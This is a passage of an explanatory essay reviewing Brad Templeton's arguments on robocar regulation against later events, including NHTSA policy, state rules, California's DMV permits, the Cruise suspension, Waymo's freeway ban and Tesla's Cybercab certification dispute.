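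NHTSA mentioned a conflict between the safety of people in two different cars, but its main example was a double-parked car that others can pass only by illegally crossing a double yellow line. This happens every day, and Templeton wanted officials to deal with it. He proposed a rule explicitly allowing robocars to break the vehicle code when that is safe and necessary to keep traffic moving. He would even have considered allowing rolling stops at empty intersections. The difficulty is that the maker's own software would decide whether breaking the law was safe.

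#### The part he liked

Templeton praised NHTSA's proposal that companies share with competitors their logs of crashes and near misses. He expected the leading companies to resist, because each had spent millions of dollars collecting such data, and he accepted that large-scale sharing might not happen without regulation.

One company's raw recordings are of limited use to another, whose sensors are different and sit in different places. Templeton proposed that companies instead share what the car has worked out about its surroundings. A simulator could then present the same cyclist or stalled truck to any company's software, and developers could rerun every situation after each update to check that nothing had stopped working. He wanted the government to help pay for an open-source version, which would let a small team test an idea cheaply and without putting anyone at risk.

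### The 2017 reversal

The new administration replaced the policy a year later. Templeton reviewed the replacement in *New NHTSA Robocar regulations are a major, but positive, reversal* (Robohub, 15 September 2017). The new policy was 26 pages long, had 12 safety elements instead of 15, and no longer included the section on ethics. He summed up its first piece of advice as "Do the stuff you're already doing". He approved of its clearer statement that the elements were voluntary. He also approved of the distinction between public goals, which are the government's business, and the means of reaching them, which he would leave to industry. He thought NHTSA seemed to have paid attention to criticism like his.

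Templeton still suspected that companies would face pressure to conform and greater liability if they didn't. NHTSA still wanted them to document their reasoning in ways that machine learning might not allow. It had reduced data sharing to a call for a common format, which he expected the large companies to keep as minimal as possible. The guidance also lacked the protections he wanted for privacy, where he thought companies had a poor record, and for civil rights, such as limits on police powers over cars. These complaints are consistent with his general rule, which is to regulate where an industry has already shown that people can't trust it.

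In *New laissez-faire robocar rules may arise*, written in June 2017 when few details were public, Templeton welcomed reports that draft bills in Congress would reverse the move towards pre-market regulation. He said NHTSA had proposed giving itself this power, but this overstated what the agency had written. He found the bills' preemption of state rules "harder to judge".

The House passed one of these bills, the SELF DRIVE Act, by voice vote on 6 September 2017. Chiem (2017), in *3 Takeaways From The Self-Driving Car Bill*, reported that experts thought the bill gave companies the regulatory clarity they had long wanted. It would have expanded federal preemption and allowed far more exemptions from the vehicle safety standards. At the time, NHTSA could exempt no more than 2,500 of a maker's vehicles a year, for two years at a time. The bill would have extended the period to four years and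 raised the annual limit in stages, according to *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank.

The Senate never voted on its companion bill, the AV START Act, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. The limit of 2,500 was still in force in September 2026.

### Are 50 sets of state rules tolerable?

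NHTSA argued in 2016 that a manufacturer should be able to develop one fleet instead of 50 versions. A coalition that included Ford, Google, Volvo, Uber and Lyft also feared that state rules would differ too much. Ian Adams, of the R Street think tank, co-wrote a letter to congressional staff in favor of preempting state rules on the design, construction and software of autonomous vehicles.

Templeton argued instead, in August 2016, for letting states set their own rules. He said most differences between states would affect only software, and a car could switch rules at the border. Cars already have to cope with different traffic laws in every state and city. Robotaxis would rarely leave their home city, and on a longer trip a passenger could change cars at the state line. States could also try different approaches and copy the ones that worked. If California banned empty cars, as it was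 then proposing to do, Texas would still allow them, and the mistake would stay in one state. He expected the rules to converge by the time companies were making tens of millions of robocars.

Waymo's expansion across Arizona, California and Texas supports Templeton's view so far, since differing state rules did not stop the leading company. The expansion doesn't show that complying with those rules was inexpensive. Software can switch rules at a state border, but engineers still have to test it under each set, and a small company has fewer engineers to do that. Templeton often warns about such costs when he discusses regulation in general.

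Templeton conceded that variety would be a real burden if states required different hardware or each had a complex certification process. He also thought that privately owned cars used for long trips were a different matter from robotaxis. Long-distance trucks are an even harder case, because they often have to cross state lines and nobody wants to move the cargo to another truck at the border. States are already writing separate rules for these trucks (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Templeton's argument is therefore strongest for city robotaxis.

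Federal law bars states from setting their own standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical. In 2016 no federal standard covered how a robocar drives. Templeton asked the federal government to wait, which left states free to experiment but also to write the early rules he dislikes.

### Cars without pedals

Waymo could expand without new federal rules partly because it used cars with ordinary controls. Zoox, the Amazon-owned company that Templeton once advised, built a vehicle with two benches facing each other and no steering wheel. It first certified that the vehicle met the federal standards, but withdrew that claim after NHTSA investigated. About a year later, on 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for limited commercial use. The Associated Press's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*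 (2026) reported that Zoox could begin charging for rides once it had state and local approval. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that there "was no data behind the promises".

For a vehicle like this, an exemption works much like pre-market approval, since the company has to persuade the agency before it can start its business. Templeton expected in 2016 that unconventional cars would have this problem. The cause, however, was a set of old standards, some of which regulators wrote long after the technology had settled. One of them requires brakes to be operated by a foot control. Nobody objected to this prescriptive rule while every car had a driver, but it became an obstacle for cars without one. Waiting for a technology to mature before regulating it does not prevent this problem. A functional standard for stopping distance could have applied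 to cars with and without drivers.

Tesla chose to certify its own car, the Cybercab, a two-seater without permanently attached pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin and told NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), said the agency would consider how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car.

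A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, to be answered under oath. It asked how a car without a foot control could meet the brake standard, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify it. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but that the public version was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

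Lawyers and safety experts disagree about how much this inquiry can achieve. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. Philip Koopman suggested that Tesla might interpret the standards creatively and put large numbers of cars on the road while regulators spent years resolving the dispute. Roy (2026), in *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service*, also quoted a former senior NHTSA official who said the agency had not always won such cases in court.

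Judging by what he wrote in 2016, Templeton would presumably oppose requiring a driverless car to have a brake pedal, but he also defended self-certification on the ground that a false declaration gets a maker into serious trouble. The penalty may be too small to worry Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, put the amount at stake at $139 million, about a hundredth of one percent of the company's $1.4 trillion market value. An order to take the cars off the road would matter much more. Because the reply is confidential, the public can't yet judge whether the declaration was honest.

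NHTSA is meanwhile changing the standards themselves. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported that the agency had begun work on eight rules within a year, including rules on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. In June the agency proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals. The existing standards apply until NHTSA finishes. Templeton would probably support this kind of federal action, which removes a requirement that no longer serves a purpose.

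### Federal rules on driving behavior

The administration is also planning requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In 2016, Templeton wanted to keep this area outside regulation. His own test might now allow some of these rules, because Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after a recall. He would probably accept a narrow rule about results on such a point more readily than another long list of driving skills.

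In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters told ABC7 San Francisco that it would set nationwide standards to keep autonomous vehicles from obstructing emergency operations. NHTSA's 2016 list already included yielding to fire engines and following a police officer's directions. Templeton replied at the time that nobody disputed the need for this and that vehicle codes already required it. He was right that developers knew about the problem, but robotaxis still got in the way of first responders despite the voluntary guidance.

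If NHTSA turns its plans into binding standards, states will no longer be able to set different requirements for the same aspects of driving. That would give the industry part of the preemption it failed to get from Congress in 2017 and end some of the state experiments that Templeton wanted to continue until the right rules were clear.

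## California's permits, from the 2015 draft to the 2026 rules

California's DMV became responsible for robocars in 2012 and issued its first permits, for tests with a safety driver, in 2014, according to a summary of a DMV official's talk by the chip-design software company Cadence. In December 2015 the DMV published draft rules for the next stage, public use of the cars. Templeton criticized them a day later in *California DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead*. He opened with "Be careful what you wish for", referring to Google's request that states write such rules so that it could be sure its cars were legal.

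### The 2015 draft

The draft required every robocar to carry a licensed driver who also held a special certificate. The driver had to be "monitoring the safe operation of the vehicle at all times" and able to take over immediately. Templeton thought this clearly prohibited sleeping and might prohibit reading or watching a film.

It also ruled out Google's plan for a car with no controls for people. Google's research had led it to believe that handing control back and forth between software and a person is dangerous. The DMV promised rules for cars without controls later, without saying when. Most other carmakers were working on systems that kept a human driver, and Templeton noted that a delay would slow down their competition.

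Training drivers for the handover sounded reasonable to him, but the certificate would have had awkward effects. Nobody could borrow or rent a robocar on the spot. Visitors from other states might be unable to get a certificate, or interstate law might excuse them from a rule that still applied to Californians. The person on board would also be responsible for every traffic violation. A carmaker can promise to pay for its software's mistakes, but it can't take the points on a customer's license, and the customer can hardly judge the software beforehand.

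The testing rules already in force excluded delivery robots because they required a human safety driver and a physical steering system. Starship, which Templeton advised, planned to keep its robots on sidewalks only at first, so he had an interest in his complaint about the rules. He was still right that these requirements made no sense for a vehicle that can't hold a person, though the DMV could reasonably have asked for someone to supervise from nearby.

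Templeton predicted that companies already in California would keep their research there, because moving is expensive and Silicon Valley has other attractions. But he expected them to plan their first commercial services in places with a definite timetable, and new companies to have less reason to come. California would become "just another contender", he wrote. He asked the DMV to allow unmanned vehicles that met functional safety goals, and to set a calendar date for doing so.

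### Permits for cars with nobody inside

The DMV changed course in March 2017, proposing in its statement of reasons to create a separate testing permit for vehicles that do not need a driver inside and to let companies deploy them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *California Gives the Green Light to Self-Driving Cars*, makers could certify their own driverless cars without a detailed inspection or prior testing in California. Bernard Soriano, the DMV's deputy director, expected fear of lawsuits to control when companies deployed the cars.

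This was close to what Templeton had been recommending. Ryan Calo, who teaches robot law at the University of Washington, thought it would make California "the most consciously permissive jurisdiction in the world". In remarks that Stanford CIS reproduces, he questioned self-certification, especially by less sophisticated companies, and preferred third-party audits.

IEEE Spectrum reported that the rules could take effect as early as November 2017, but the DMV could not issue driverless permits until 2 April 2018, a little over two years after the draft that Templeton attacked. Mesirow (2018), in *These self driving cars…*, reported that only one of the roughly 50 companies then testing in the state applied at first. So the lack of a driverless permit had probably held back very few companies by then, although some might have been ready sooner if they had known the date in advance.

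Templeton's prediction about research was correct. California had 69 permits for testing with a safety driver, according to Cadence's summary from about 2019. His prediction about first services also has some support, since Waymo applied to run taxis without safety drivers around Phoenix. But Phoenix has wide, straight roads, little fog and light traffic, so Waymo might have chosen it regardless of the rules.

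Uber left California because of the state's rules, though not because of the 2015 draft. It refused to apply for a testing permit, which would have required it to disclose how often its safety drivers had to take over. The DMV revoked its cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. But by March 2017 it had agreed to register in California, according to The Verge. A year later, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. That car had a safety driver, as California also required, so it isn't clear that a California permit would have saved her.

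Templeton's larger warning, that California would lose its lead, did not come true. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxis may charge for rides, approved round-the-clock service in San Francisco for Cruise and Waymo. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger territory for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. But California had by then dropped the rule that Templeton said would lose it the lead, so the outcome doesn't show that he was wrong about the rule.

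It does count against his belief that bans are very hard to lift, but the DMV was revising a draft, which is politically easier than repealing a rule already in force. The state's ban on autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more supports Templeton better, since it kept driverless freight trucks out until April 2026. The delivery vehicles he worried about also had to wait, as the DMV did not propose rules for light-duty ones until 2019.

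### The Cruise suspension

The DMV first tried persuasion with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Within ten days of the round-the-clock approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was heading to an emergency. San Francisco's fire chief had already complained that it was not firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles". The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city during the investigation, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company agreed. Templeton thinks officials should deal with developers in roughly this way, although Cruise knew that the DMV could also suspend its permits.

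The more serious crash came at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

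Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. It learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Fortune (2023) reported a similar accusation from the utilities commission, which said that Cruise did not provide the video until 19 October and had told one of the commission's analysts by phone that the car stopped immediately.

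Cruise denied misleading investigators, but Mission Local noted that the company had also shown the San Francisco Chronicle a video that ended after the first stop. Cruise could simply have told officials on 3 October that its car had dragged someone, regardless of what they saw on the screen.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. It gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Police could impound any car Cruise operated under a suspended permit. Cruise could request a hearing, but that would not pause the suspension. It could still test with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

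The permit system did not prevent the crash. The DMV had approved the cars without discovering that one might drive off with a person underneath it, which fits Templeton's view that officials can't find such faults in advance. The DMV then acted after the harm, as he recommends, but it could do so within weeks only because Cruise needed its permission to operate. A lawsuit might have taken years, and it would have compensated the victim without taking any cars off the road.

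Even so, Cruise's suspension came 22 days after the crash, and the DMV did not have the full video for the first 11. In his advice to governments, Templeton wrote that "What the cars do on the roads will certainly be in the open". The public can usually see that a robocar has crashed, but the crucial evidence in this case was on Cruise's own cameras, and the DMV learned what was missing only because a second agency happened to know. This is another reason for a rule on disclosing crash data.

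The crash ruined Cruise. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million, that California regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful, and that GM closed the company in December 2024. Losing permission to carry passengers in California probably hurt Cruise far more than the settlement did. If so, companies may fear a regulator's power to stop a fleet more than they fear the damages Templeton relies on.

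### The 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted a full revision of its rules, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company must now test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

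The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver has about an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. A system that crashed twice as often would still have a 67% chance. The miles can reveal gross faults, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

A safety case lets a company explain in its own terms why an unusual design is safe, so it is close to the functional approach Templeton requested in 2015. The DMV still has to accept the argument before the company can start, which makes this a form of pre-market approval. The required miles are manageable for a small firm with a few cars, at least compared with the hundreds of millions needed to prove that a system is safe.

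Companies must also report system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck in the road and miles driven. These reports supply some of the data that Teoh and colleagues wanted from every operator.

Several other rules respond to problems that firefighters and police had already encountered. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give them a way to override a car manually. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order closing an area to robocars. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars out, and no other robocars may enter. These rules mostly require a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. Because they followed actual problems, they also satisfy Templeton's condition that officials should understand a problem before they regulate it.

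Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that in October 2026 the state added penalties for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Templeton had once suggested letting empty robocars wait in front of fire hydrants, provided they always moved when they heard a fire engine or got a signal from dispatch. One of the new emergency orders could provide that signal. But his exception makes sense only if the cars reliably get out of the way, and the state's decision to add a 30-minute penalty suggests that they don't always do so.

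### Tickets for robots

Until 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because state law required them to cite a human driver. When officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, they could only notify the company. Parking tickets go to a vehicle's owner, and Waymo had received 589 in a year, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*.

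Since 1 July 2026 an officer can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. If it doesn't, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its driverless permit, according to a California DMV memo (2026).

Templeton objected in a Forbes column headed "California Lets Cops Give Tickets To Robocars, Which Is Ridiculous". He argued that tickets control human drivers through fear of random enforcement, but "robots don't feel fear, and companies don't feel the cost". According to a machine-written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, he prefers measures that affect a company's permits or public trust, or that improve the cars.

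The column follows from his older advice, in which he questioned whether robocars need traffic laws at all. Traffic codes exist because millions of people make their own decisions behind the wheel and officials can't talk to each of them. Every robocar drives as its team programmed it, so he would have officials "get all the developers in a room" instead.

Templeton is right that a fine designed for one careless driver means little to a company the size of Waymo, but the Californian notice does more than a ticket because it goes to the agency that controls the company's permit. Ten notices about the same illegal turn would show the DMV that the software has a fault and give it a reason to call the kind of meeting he wants. The phone call from San Bruno was closer to his informal method, but it left no official record that the DMV could use to check whether Waymo had changed anything.

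Templeton's meeting also works only if the company can fix the fault once it agrees to. Waymo's recall over school buses had not fixed the problem, and in 2026 the company had the same difficulty with freeway construction.

### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips to California passengers in November 2025. In mid-April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and the company restricted freeway driving there while it worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered lanes under active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to American Bazaar (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that its software had prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the work zone, or both.

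Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day. It publicly linked the pause to its cars' performance in freeway construction zones but, as SFist (2026) noted, cited no particular incident. The count of seven cars appeared in June in the documents for a recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis. Waymo had acted quickly and without an order, much as Templeton expects of a careful developer, but the public got the details from a filing that federal law required.

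Freeway service returned gradually from late July, starting in Phoenix. In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Maxwell (2026) also described this incident in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

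On 11 November the DMV amended Waymo's permit to ban driverless operation on California freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, despite the corrections made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The April rules had spelled out the DMV's power to impose such limits on location, speed, weather or fleet size. Waymo could therefore continue on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, whereas Cruise had lost its entire driverless service in the state.

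Templeton called his column on the order "California DMV Pulls Waymo From Freeways. When Should They Do That?" In his earlier advice to governments, he accepted forced shutdowns only for more serious risks. The DMV had a good case by that standard, because it acted after a correction had failed, the people in danger were road workers on foot, and it stopped only the kind of driving in which the fault had appeared.

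Waymo's low overall crash rates don't show that its cars are safe enough on freeways. Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of their comparison, and an average over all roads can hide a serious weakness in one situation. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that acceptable safety also depends on whether a system drives negligently and whether it shifts risk onto other people. Road workers, for example, don't benefit when a passenger has a safer trip across town. But some passengers who lose their freeway ride will travel with human drivers instead, and nobody has published figures comparing the two risks.

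In the same advice, Templeton had also proposed that governments enter every construction zone in a database that robocar operators could subscribe to, and put cheap transponders on construction equipment in case a crew forgot. This might have helped in Phoenix, because Waymo told NHTSA that the zones there were "pre-planned", so an agency could have listed them beforehand. But Templeton also insisted that robocars must not depend on such help, and a car that drives past closure signs does not meet that requirement.

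The order covered only California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Templeton had expected that under separate state rules, one state's mistake would affect only that state. But Waymo uses much the same software everywhere, so a fault that California regulators identify is hard to ignore in Arizona. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.
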